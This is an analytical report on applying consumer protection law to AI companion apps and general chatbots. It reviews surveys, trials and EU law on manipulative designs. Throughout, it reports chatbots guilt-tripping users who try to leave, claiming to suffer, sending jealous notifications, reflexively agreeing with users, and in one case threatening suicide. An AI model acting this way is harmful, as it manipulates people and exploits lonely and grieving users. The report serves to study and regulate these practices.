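# Applying vulnerable-consumer protection to emotionally engaging AI products

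## What is an emotionally engaging AI product, and who counts as a vulnerable consumer?

Emotionally engaging AI products are chatbots that people have personal conversations with and that some users become attached to. They run on large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to reply fluently to what people type or say. Some companies sell these chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Others sell them as tools for work and study, but some users confide in them anyway. Consumer protection law long predates both kinds of product, but it gives special protection to customers whom sellers can easily exploit. How far it protects a bereaved adult who pays for a chatbot's company depends partly on how the product makes money and partly on what lawyers mean by a vulnerable consumer.

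### Companion apps and general assistants

A companion app is an AI product that its maker sells as a friend, partner or confidant. On Replika, users shape their own character's looks and personality. On Character.AI, they talk to characters that they or other users have written, many of them from films, games and history. *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, defines AI companions as chatbots for "personalised, emotionally engaging interactions" and notes that the EU has no law specific to them. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a chatbot sold for many tasks, though some people use it as a companion.

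Sources disagree on whether lawmakers should distinguish AI companions from general assistants. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, argues that they should not, because the risks come from the underlying model and from design features, such as excessive agreement and techniques that prolong a conversation, which a general assistant can also have. AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), from researchers at Trinity College Dublin, argues that explicitly marketing a product as a companion gives it more influence, especially over minors and emotionally vulnerable people. The commission is probably right about the source of the harm, but marketing still matters for consumer law because a company that advertises friendship can hardly deny that it foresaw lonely customers. A regulator would need other evidence that the maker of a general assistant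 foresaw them, such as what users had told the product.

### How many people use them

Estimates for the United States run from 4% to 27%, mostly because surveys count different things. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. About half used chatbots, and 44% used ChatGPT. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026), a chart from the same survey, shows that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Young adults stand out, with one in five of those under 30 saying they get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

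The 27% figure comes from the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an Elon University survey. It is the share of adult internet users who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Two-thirds of this group had used one for entertainment, 20% when feeling lonely, and 9% for romantic chat. Those who had turned to one when lonely make up about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's figure for companionship. These lower figures are the better guide to how many people use chatbots for companionship in the ordinary sense.

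British figures vary just as widely. JCOTS cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute in which around a third of respondents had used chatbots for emotional support in the past year. Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) describes its author's smaller survey of 750 people, in which nearly one in 20 relied on AI for such support. Most of the gap is probably because people can use AI for support once in a year without relying on it.

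Emotional dependence is narrower still. It means relying on a product for comfort or connection to the point that stopping or cutting back is distressing. No survey here measures it directly. The closest question comes from Elon's pollsters, who asked their 27% how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. Of that group, 24% would miss it a lot, 40% a bit, and 36% not at all. The 24%, or between 6% and 7% of adult internet users, looks more like an upper limit than an estimate of dependence, because missing something a lot can fall well short of distress.

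Most of these people do not use companion apps. Of the group that Elon surveyed, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. The survey did not establish which chatbot they confided in, but about half of them regularly used only one. General assistants also have so many users that even a small share is a large number of people. ChatGPT's mobile app passed one billion monthly users in May 2026, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower (2026), so one per cent of its users is about ten million people.

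Companion apps have a smaller audience that stays longer. A former chief executive of Character.AI said the company had more than 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on it, according to the Chinese news report *一家AI明星公司申请破产* (Liu, 2026). DatingNews, citing Sensor Tower data, reports that Americans spent about 705 million hours on companion apps in early 2026, up from about 580 million in the first quarter of 2025. In the same research, 12% of people aged 18 to 24 had used a companion app in the past three months, and only a third of those were looking for real companionship. The number of apps has grown faster than the audience. The Dublin researchers cite a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and at least 337 by July 2025, and Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* gives a later count of almost 500.

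### How attachment earns money

Companion apps draw on subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and each rewards something slightly different.

Character.AI took most of its revenue in 2025 from a subscription of $9.99 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Replika's yearly subscription cost $60 when the robotics researcher Daniella DiPaola and the law professor Ryan Calo examined it, and it included voice calls, selfies and augmented-reality outings with the character. A company that charges a flat fee benefits when customers renew, and customers renew when they would find it painful to leave. Extra use brings in no more money and raises the company's costs, because every reply takes computing power. Companies that sell general assistants by subscription also benefit from renewals, though most of their customers have other reasons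 to stay, such as work and information searches.

In-app purchase systems reward intense use. Replika's users earn coins and gems by talking to their character, or buy more with real money, and spend them on the character's clothes, interests and personality traits. DiPaola and Calo observe in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability* that customers in effect pay for different levels of interpersonal interaction. Three of the five apps that the AI Accountability Lab tested (Linky, Paradot and Replika) also score the user's "relationship" with the character, and higher scores unlock features such as greater intimacy.

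Advertising is the one source of income that rises directly with the time users spend in an app. Character.AI introduced advertisements in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, according to a court declaration by its chief executive, reported by the news site 404 Media and summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Its monthly advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in 13 months, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026). Liftoff, one of its advertising suppliers, reports in *Character.AI optimizes ad monetization across 1+ hour of daily user engagement* that more advertising formats were added because two were not considered enough for an app where people spend more than an hour a day. All five apps in the Dublin study acknowledge tracking their users and using data for advertisements,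 but the researchers could not tell from the policies whether that included what people had said in their chats.

None of this guarantees a profit. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). According to figures relayed by Bot Mutiny, its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, it spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, and by August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. One reading is that the company was short of cash throughout and responded by finding more ways to charge its existing users and sell their attention. That fits the sequence of events at least as well as the reading that exploiting attachment is unprofitable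 and will therefore stop on its own, though one company is thin evidence either way. A court also can't prohibit an incentive to exploit users, only a practice, so someone has to identify what a company did and to whom.

### The average consumer

EU and UK courts normally judge a commercial practice by its likely effect on the average consumer, a person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. This person is a legal construct, not a statistical finding. A judge has to ask only whether a reasonably careful person would probably have fallen for a sales message, not whether a particular buyer did. American law on deceptive practices similarly considers a consumer who acts reasonably.

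The average-consumer standard lets businesses predict how a court will see their conduct, and it avoids banning every advertisement that someone might misread. But it disadvantages people who are less careful than it assumes, whether always or temporarily. In the general sense, a vulnerable consumer is someone who is more easily harmed or influenced by a practice than the average consumer. Each body of law has its own definition, and the definitions rest on three different ideas of where vulnerability comes from.

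### Group, circumstance and design

The most familiar approach defines vulnerable people as members of a group, usually by age or illness. US law on children's online data, for example, protects only those under 13. DiPaola and Calo call this a binary, in which a person is either in the protected class or out of it. Binaries are easy to administer, since a company knows in advance whom it must take care with and a regulator doesn't have to prove anything about any individual. But they miss vulnerable people outside the class. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop collecting Italian users' data, and based its case on the risk to children. Luka, apparently in response, removed erotic conversation from the app for everyone. No rule had classed adults with romantic attachments to their characters as vulnerable, yet they took the change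 so badly that the company posted information on suicide prevention. It later restored the old personalities for users who had joined before that February.

Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances, such as grief, isolation or a lost job, and can affect anyone. DiPaola and Calo adopt the bioethicist Florencia Luna's view of vulnerability as a layer that a person can gain and lose, rather than a fixed label. They imagine a man with no disability who goes through a trauma, starts drinking and becomes attached to a Replika character. He is open to exploitation but fits no protected class. People in such circumstances are also more likely to be harmed by subscription traps and pressure selling in ordinary online commerce, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Review of Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability* (2024). These circumstances are not rare. The Bennett School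 of Public Policy post cites official statistics that put chronic loneliness at 7.1% of British adults, about 3.8 million people. The rate among those aged 16 to 29 is nearly four times the rate among those over 70.

Sellers usually cannot see the circumstances that make a customer vulnerable. A shop assistant does not know that a customer's wife has died, but a chatbot's user may tell it so. In Elon's group, 39% had told an AI things they would not tell other people. It may still be arguable whether a company knows something because a user typed it in a chat. But "we had no way of knowing" is a much weaker defence if the company's product stores what the user said about the funeral and refers to it a week later.

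The third idea is that the product itself makes people vulnerable. *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) calls this digital vulnerability, a universal state of defencelessness against power imbalances created by automated commerce, customer data and the way digital marketplaces are built. Its abstract describes the condition as "architectural, relational, and data-driven". "Architectural" refers to the design of the screen and the choices on it, "relational" to the continuing tie between a customer and a seller who keeps learning, and "data-driven" to the records that make the learning possible. Micklitz, who co-wrote the paper, explains the mechanism in a set of lecture slides, *Digital and Financial Vulnerability in Payment Services* (2023). Companies collect data continuously and test versions of a design against each other, and machine learning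 can find a person's insecurities and fears. This can make people vulnerable even if they belong to no legal category of the vulnerable.

DiPaola and Calo extend this work to artificial characters. Helberger and colleagues focus on the relationship between customer and seller, but a companion app adds a second relationship, between the customer and a simulated person whom the seller controls. DiPaola and Calo call the result socio-digital vulnerability and describe three forms. It is decisional when a company interferes with what people choose, for instance by exploiting a known bias to sell something. It is social when the company shapes or fakes their social surroundings, and constitutive when it works on their beliefs and their sense of who they are. They concede that the constitutive form is the most speculative, and they warn that technology companies have reason to exaggerate how well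 they can steer people. They give a plausible example of the first two forms combined, in which a company encourages flirtation between user and character, then offers erotic chat as a paid extra late at night, when users are most susceptible. They hold that it is wrong to take advantage of vulnerable people and also wrong to make people vulnerable for that purpose. The other two ideas don't cover the second wrong because they take the customer's weakness as a given.

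One objection to treating digital vulnerability as universal is that the vulnerable consumer and the average consumer would be the same person, so the term would no longer single out anyone for extra protection. The OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023) comes close to the universal view, concluding that most consumers, if not all, may experience vulnerability online. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, recommends a cautious approach that keeps the average consumer as the benchmark and writes recent rulings of the EU's highest court into the explanatory text of the planned Digital Fairness Act, with attention to how digital vulnerability depends on a person's situation.

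The objection succeeds against digital vulnerability as a way of sorting people, but it is much weaker if the term describes what a company has done. Two adults may be equally robust when they install a companion app, yet six months later one of them may be unable to bear closing it. If the company tested its farewell messages until they had that effect, the useful evidence is in the test results rather than the user's medical history. Experiments are needed to establish how often companies do this kind of thing and how well it works.

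### The legal tools and an example

Three kinds of legal tool are available. Unfair practice tests prohibit conduct that is likely to distort consumers' decisions. The American version instead prohibits conduct that is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Duties of care, like those in finance and gambling, require a business to take steps to prevent foreseeable harm to its customers. Rules for one product or feature set specific requirements, such as a notice that a chatbot is not human.

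An invented case makes it easier to compare them. Suppose that a company sells a companion app, the example app, for $70 a year. No such product exists, though its price is not far from Replika's. One of its users is a lonely adult who has told it of a recent bereavement. The app has four practices:

- (a) When the user says goodbye, it answers with guilt.
- (b) When the user is distressed, it offers a paid upgrade.
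- (c) It tells the user that it suffers when left alone.
- (d) It moves the personality that the user has grown used to behind a higher price.

Age gives this user no special protection, and nothing in the facts suggests an illness. Loneliness and grief are circumstances, and the company has a record of at least the grief, in the user's own words. The attachment to a particular personality is different because it did not exist before the user began using the product. Practice (b) exploits the loneliness and grief, while the other three exploit the attachment, which (a) and (c) may also deepen. In (b) and (d), the company asks for money outright. In (a) and (c), it seeks only the user's time, so applying any test based on consumers' decisions will require showing that staying in a conversation is the relevant kind of decision.

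## Which designs could exploit emotional dependence, and what do they do to users?

Seven designs matter most: messages that discourage users from leaving when they say goodbye, claims to have feelings, constant agreement, unprompted messages, offers timed to the user's mood, advertising inside intimate conversation, and sudden changes to a companion's personality. The example app uses versions of four of them. A court or regulator may need separate evidence that a design changes what people do, that it harms them, and that it harms some identifiable people more than others. These claims are easy to confuse, but an experiment in which people stay longer in a chat doesn't establish harm, and a survey finding that heavy users are lonely doesn't show that the app caused their loneliness.

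### Messages that resist a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, so the software can detect when they are about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined three sets of real conversations and found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of them, with much higher rates in long conversations. A reply that keeps the user typing gives the company more chances to show advertisements and sell extras.

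The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pose as a user on six popular companion apps. After four exchanges of small talk, the simulated user said goodbye, and the researchers recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app, and two of them classified the replies by hand. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative by the researchers' definitions: 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the character would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which its maker sells for mental wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

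These figures describe what new accounts receive after a few minutes. Long-standing users may receive more or fewer of these replies. It is also unclear who is responsible for them. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from developers' instructions, training that rewards engagement, or an unintended side effect. On Character.AI, where users write many of the characters, a character's author may be as responsible for a clingy reply as the company is.

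The same researchers then tested whether these replies keep people from leaving. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built for the study, and then said goodbye. Each person received at random either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones based on the audit, and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. After the neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. After a reply that hinted at one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. After a plea of the kind in practice (a), in which Jessie claimed to exist only for the user, they stayed for 42 seconds. A second experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 1,160, found the same effect for the hint, which worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15.

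Questionnaire answers suggested that people stayed out of curiosity after the hint, and that anger was one reason they sent extra messages after all five replies. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed, and neither did guilt, which is unsurprising between strangers. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving and 43% replied politely, so some of what a company would record as engagement was people trying to leave without being rude.

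The evidence that this design changes behaviour is therefore strong, but only for a narrow outcome. The largest effect was about 80 extra seconds in a single paid session, and the study involved no subscriptions and no follow-up. But the hint worked on ordinary adults with no attachment to the character, so a regulator could show an effect without proving that the user was vulnerable.

Customer dissatisfaction may not stop these tactics either. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to abandon the app. Pleas and physical restraint scored 70 and 74 out of 100, against 46 for a neutral goodbye. The hint scored 43, no worse than neutral, although it had been by far the most effective at keeping people. Noticing the manipulation offers some defence. De Freitas (2026), in a webinar also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, reported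 that people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to stay out of curiosity.

Guilt may matter more once a bond exists. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but the character's farewell made her doubt the decision. Another participant tried to leave a Character.AI companion that had become possessive, and it threatened suicide. A user had based that character on a figure in a book who had a mental illness. Interviews with 16 volunteers can't establish how common these tactics are, but they show that the tactics from the audit also appear in relationships that have lasted for months.

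### Claims to have feelings

A character that seems to need its user makes staying away feel like neglect. The company gains return visits, and perhaps a subscription renewal from someone who would feel cruel cancelling. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that her companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him. Another, whose companion was ChatGPT, a general assistant, told it that he was tired of studying, and it said he might stop talking to it once his life improved. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, recommends that a chatbot never express jealousy, neediness or distress when its user leaves.

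The best experimental evidence is a British trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They identified a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, and added or subtracted it to produce five versions of the model that differed in warmth. The warmer versions simulated emotion, claimed life experiences, joked and expressed interest in the user. A sample of 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

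The warm versions left people about six points sadder, on a scale of 100, when conversations ended, and about six points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Users rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session, but only four points more at the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they like less and less. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effect, and the warmest put people off. This is little reassurance, because in the researchers' tests of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model was already more than halfway from neutral to the most effective setting.

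Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the conversations more while liking them less. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more fell into this group. This pattern in questionnaire answers falls far short of a diagnosis of dependence. The trial also varied humour, friendliness and simulated emotion together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from claims to have feelings. There is good evidence that a warm design increases attachment, but only suggestive evidence that practice (c), in which the app claims to suffer when left alone, does so.

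Such a claim may affect people even if they don't believe it. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study knew his companion was virtual but was still deeply moved when she said she wished she could cook for him. Repeated conversations with the warm versions did, however, raise belief that AI is really conscious, by about five points out of 100.

### Constant agreement and unprompted messages

Developers train chatbots partly on which replies people prefer, and people tend to prefer replies that take their side. A chatbot can therefore become constantly agreeable even if nobody set out to exploit lonely customers. The company still benefits, because users who always feel understood have a reason to come back. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her AI companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It praised her for protecting herself, and she began to seek its judgement more often.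 Another participant went to her companion because it reliably agreed that her boyfriend was wrong.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined how personal conversations with AI affect people's preferences. It used data from a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Among participants assigned personal topics, the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 32% to 43%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 83% to 72%. Among those assigned impersonal topics, almost nothing changed. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the personal conversations probably caused the shift.

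It is harder to tell whether agreement caused this. People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose AI at the end, but so were people who shared more problems, and the two naturally go together. Validation also differs from agreement, since a chatbot can tell someone that their anger is understandable without telling them that they are right. Finally, the outcome was a stated preference, and Shi and colleagues did not observe whom people actually turned to.

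Their laboratory experiments are weaker evidence than they first appear. After a five-minute conversation about an emotional experience, 70% of those who had talked to an AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human stranger. But about 68% of the first group and about 62% of the second had already chosen AI before the conversation. Most of the gap therefore comes from people who talked to a human and found that they liked it.

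Unprompted messages reach people when they aren't using the app. A phone notification in the character's voice looks like a message from a friend, and the company gains a session the user hadn't planned. When one woman in Chen and Hiniker's study visited her boyfriend, her Character.AI companion sent notifications asking why she was "with a person and not me". Another participant suspected that her companion's messages were partly the platform nudging her to chat, yet still thought the companion might need company more than she did. These accounts establish that companies send such messages and that the messages can sound jealous, but not how many extra sessions they produce. The companies could check that in their records.

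### Offers and advertising inside the conversation

To time an offer to a user's mood, a company needs to know how the user feels and have something to sell. Chatbot users reveal a lot about how they feel. Participants in the British trial rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, and a month of emotional conversations raised it further. A companion chatbot could respond to a message about a bad night by offering a paid voice call, when the user is least inclined to think about the price.

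The evidence that this works is indirect. De Freitas and colleagues describe a farewell tactic in which a character mentions a selfie and asks whether the user wants to see it. On an app that charges for selfies, the same line would be a sales pitch, but the experiments measured time and messages, not purchases. Individual users can spend a lot. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, mentions a press report of a married man who spent $10,000 in an app on a virtual girlfriend. That doesn't show that anyone timed the offers, and an outsider would struggle to find out. A regulator with access to a company's sales data could compare purchases after distressed messages with purchases at other times.

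Figueroa mainly discusses advertising that appears as part of the conversation. Users can recognise a banner beside a chat as an advertisement, but when a companion comforts someone who can't sleep and recommends a brand of sleeping tablets, it uses the trust that the user has placed in the character, and an advertiser pays the company for this. Figueroa expects the loss to each user to look trivial but the effect across millions of conversations to be large, because people would no longer know when they were being sold something. The argument concerns what such advertising does to the conversations themselves. Experiments like those De Freitas and colleagues ran on goodbyes would be needed to show that it also changes what people buy, or that grieving users are easier to sell to.

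### Sudden changes to a companion's personality

A company can alter a companion overnight by changing the underlying model, the safety rules or what a subscription includes. De Freitas and colleagues write that users reported grief-like reactions when Luka removed erotic conversation from Replika in February 2023, and they take these reactions as a sign of how deep the bonds were. Figueroa points to a similar case in China the same year, when the abrupt closure of a popular "boyfriend" app left women distressed.

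*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examines how people describe such losses in five Reddit communities devoted to AI companions. How badly people take a loss depends on whom they hold responsible, whether they think the change can be reversed, who initiated it, and how human the companion seemed. Many also distinguish the companion from the technology that runs it, which helps explain why an update can feel more like something a company has done to a partner than like a worse product. People who post in these communities are probably among the most attached users, so their posts are evidence of what the distress is like but not of how common it is.

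Milder distress appeared in the British trial, which used a general sample. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. At the end of the trial, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to it only once. If a month of short conversations with an assigned chatbot has this effect, distress among people who have chosen a companion and kept it for years is credible.

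Luka did not obviously gain from the removal, but a company could exploit the reversal. Once users have shown how much they want a particular personality back, the company knows it could charge them to restore it, as in practice (d). Evidence of distress supports the claim that withdrawing a companion can hurt people, but the Reddit posts are little help in estimating how many would pay to avoid it.

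### Relief from loneliness

Companions also help people, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to one reduced loneliness, both right after a conversation and over a week. It helped more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using an AI that only performed tasks, and about as much as talking to a human stranger, mainly because people felt heard. De Freitas, the leading critic of manipulative goodbyes, led earlier research that reached the same conclusion.

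Later results are more mixed. In another study in that review, texting daily with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a companion, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial in which loneliness fell over a semester among all the students, and faster among those who used an AI wellbeing app. In the British trial, people who used a warm version for four weeks ended up no less lonely or depressed than those who used a cold one. The warm versions improved people's mood just after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

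These findings are compatible. A companion can make a lonely evening better without making the person less lonely a month later, and an app designed to improve students' wellbeing may do more good than a model that is merely affectionate. The British trial also compared one chatbot with another and did not select lonely people, so it could have missed a benefit to those who need company most. There is good evidence of short-term relief, but not yet of lasting relief. These benefits do little to excuse a manipulative design in law, because Flourish offers support without manipulative goodbyes. They are, however, a reason to avoid rules that would make AI companionship itself hard to obtain.

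### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the main results of the MIT and OpenAI trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned each of the 981 participants to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the month, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

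But participants chose how long to talk, so those having a bad month may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the slight average fall in loneliness could have come from the season. The comparison of voice with text is also harder to interpret than the random assignment suggests. Voice users seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users once the researchers adjusted for daily use, but voice led people to talk for longer, so the adjustment removes part of the effect that a regulator would want to know about.

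Participants also spent little time with the chatbot. They averaged a little over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, whereas Character.AI has claimed an average of 75. Most had never used a companion app. The trial therefore provides evidence about light use of a general assistant, but little about the people who worry regulators most. Phang and colleagues developed the automated method used to detect emotional content in the trial's messages in a companion paper on ChatGPT use. Later researchers cite that paper as evidence that social conversation makes up only a small fraction of general assistant use.

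In the trial reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States from using more than 30 AI assistants. About half, chosen at random, were blocked for two weeks and the rest for one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot.

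This partly confirms the 2025 result but also complicates it. It is causal evidence that using an AI assistant can make people slightly lonelier. But 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so attachment to a companion can't explain the effect for most of them. The people who gained most from stopping were those who had held an account longest, not the heaviest users, which is evidence against time spent being the cause. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and that alone may have prompted some to socialise more. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness remained, although ChatGPT usage data showed no significant difference between the groups.

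*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these studies on companion apps themselves, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year on. People who were still heavily engaged had lower wellbeing, a link explained mainly by their spending less time with others in person. Use at the start did not directly predict later wellbeing, only indirectly through later engagement and social contact. The researchers measured engagement, social contact and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so unhappiness may have led to the use. The associations were small, and nearly two-thirds of the original participants had dropped out.

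Loneliness and heavy chatbot use probably each contribute to the other. Shi and colleagues cite research in which people who turn to AI for emotional support often lack access to human support, so some heavy users would be lonely even if chatbots were harmless. The randomised trials suggest that any effect of chatbots on loneliness is small for most people over a few weeks. This evidence of harm is weaker than the public debate might suggest, and weaker than the evidence that designs change behaviour. But the trials don't rule out severe harm to a few people. Lawsuits allege deaths among users, and a trial with one or two thousand participants can't detect something that rare.

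### Who is affected most

Evidence that some identifiable people suffer more is the weakest of the three kinds. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that the effects vary with age, how a person forms attachments and patterns of use, and that heavy, dependent use can deepen loneliness, particularly among people with little human support. That description fits the example app's user well. But the evidence comes mostly from observational studies of people who had chosen to use chatbots, so, like the research on heavy use, it cannot easily show whether the chatbots caused the harm.

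Fang and colleagues looked for such differences within their trial. People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others, and people who avoid their own emotions, were lonelier at the end, while those who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it. The researchers did not design the trial to test these traits, and they describe the results as exploratory. Among people who already socialised little, personal conversations led to even less contact with others. This result comes closer to the evidence the law would need because conversation topics were randomly assigned, but the effect was small and was one of many the researchers examined.

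None of these traits is a legal category, and neither Fang's trial nor the British one compared bereaved people with others. The argument that the example app's user is at special risk therefore relies on applying results from general samples to someone those samples only loosely represent. Prior use is easier to observe than personality. In Fang's trial, people who had already used companion apps became more dependent on ChatGPT than those who had not. The apps may have made them more prone to dependence, or people already prone to it may have sought out the apps. In either case, companion companies sell to these people.

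## Do European and British rules on unfair commercial practices cover these designs?

EU and UK rules on unfair commercial practices probably cover some of these designs already. They apply most clearly when a company asks a distressed user for money, and least clearly when it only tries to keep the user talking. The test under both sets of rules is whether a practice is likely to change consumers' decisions, so there is no need to prove that a product made anyone lonelier. This test suits the evidence, because experiments show changed behaviour more clearly than harm. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has not ruled on a companion app, so the answer depends on the wording of the law, cases about loans and phone contracts, and a Dutch decision about a video game.

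### Four tests, from narrow to broad

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) applies to anything a trader does that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product, before, during or after the sale. A companion app's replies fit this definition fairly easily, because the conversation is the product. National authorities and courts enforce the Directive and can apply four tests to a practice.

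The narrowest is a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, with no need to show any effect on consumers. The original list had 31 entries, and lawmakers have since added a few. One entry bans telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. That is a kind of emotional blackmail, and practice (c), in which the app claims to suffer when left alone, looks similar. But the character is not the trader, has no livelihood, and may not be asking the user to buy anything. Only lawmakers can extend the list, so a court can't apply the entry to a practice that merely resembles the banned one. Another entry bans persistent and unwanted solicitations by phone, email or other remote media. It could cover a companion that keeps sending sales messages, but probably not one that keeps writing "I miss you", particularly if the user agreed to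 notifications.

If a practice is not on the blacklist, an authority can ask whether it is misleading. A trader misleads by giving false information or by deceiving the average consumer about matters such as a product's nature, main characteristics or price. It can also mislead by leaving out information the consumer needs or by hiding the commercial purpose of the practice. In each case, the practice must be likely to lead the consumer to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made.

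Aggressive practices are the third category. Under Article 8, a practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, is likely to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, and is likely to cause a transactional decision as a result. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. The relevant factors that a court must consider under Article 9 are the timing and persistence of the practice, obstacles to ending a contract, and the exploitation of a misfortune. The last factor applies where a trader knows of a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement and uses it to influence the decision.

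The broadest test is the general clause in Article 5, which covers practices that are neither misleading nor aggressive. To breach it, a practice must fall short of professional diligence, meaning the skill and care reasonably expected of a trader under honest market practice or good faith. It must also be likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.

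The Directive protects consumers' economic interests, so a user's worsening loneliness is not in itself a breach. It also stops EU countries from adopting stricter rules in the field it covers, with exceptions that include financial services. Rules on the health and safety aspects of products fall outside it, so a country has some room to legislate on companion apps if it treats dependence as a health issue.

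### Biases and the average consumer

The average consumer is legally defined as reasonably careful, but many of these designs work on such people too. The Court of Justice dealt with this difficulty in November 2024, in a case about Compass Banca, an Italian bank. The bank offered customers an unrelated insurance policy when they signed for a personal loan. Italy's competition authority found that customers widely took the two for a single package. It treated this as an aggressive practice, fined the bank €4.7 million and wanted a seven-day gap between the two signatures.

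*Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) describes how Italy's Council of State asked the Court whether the average consumer should still be considered a perfectly rational economic actor, given what psychologists know about how people decide. The Court replied that the average consumer had never been perfectly rational, only *reasonably* observant, so a court can take cognitive biases into account. But a risk that a bias will operate is not enough. It must be "duly established" that, in the particular circumstances, the practice affects the average consumer enough to materially distort their behaviour.

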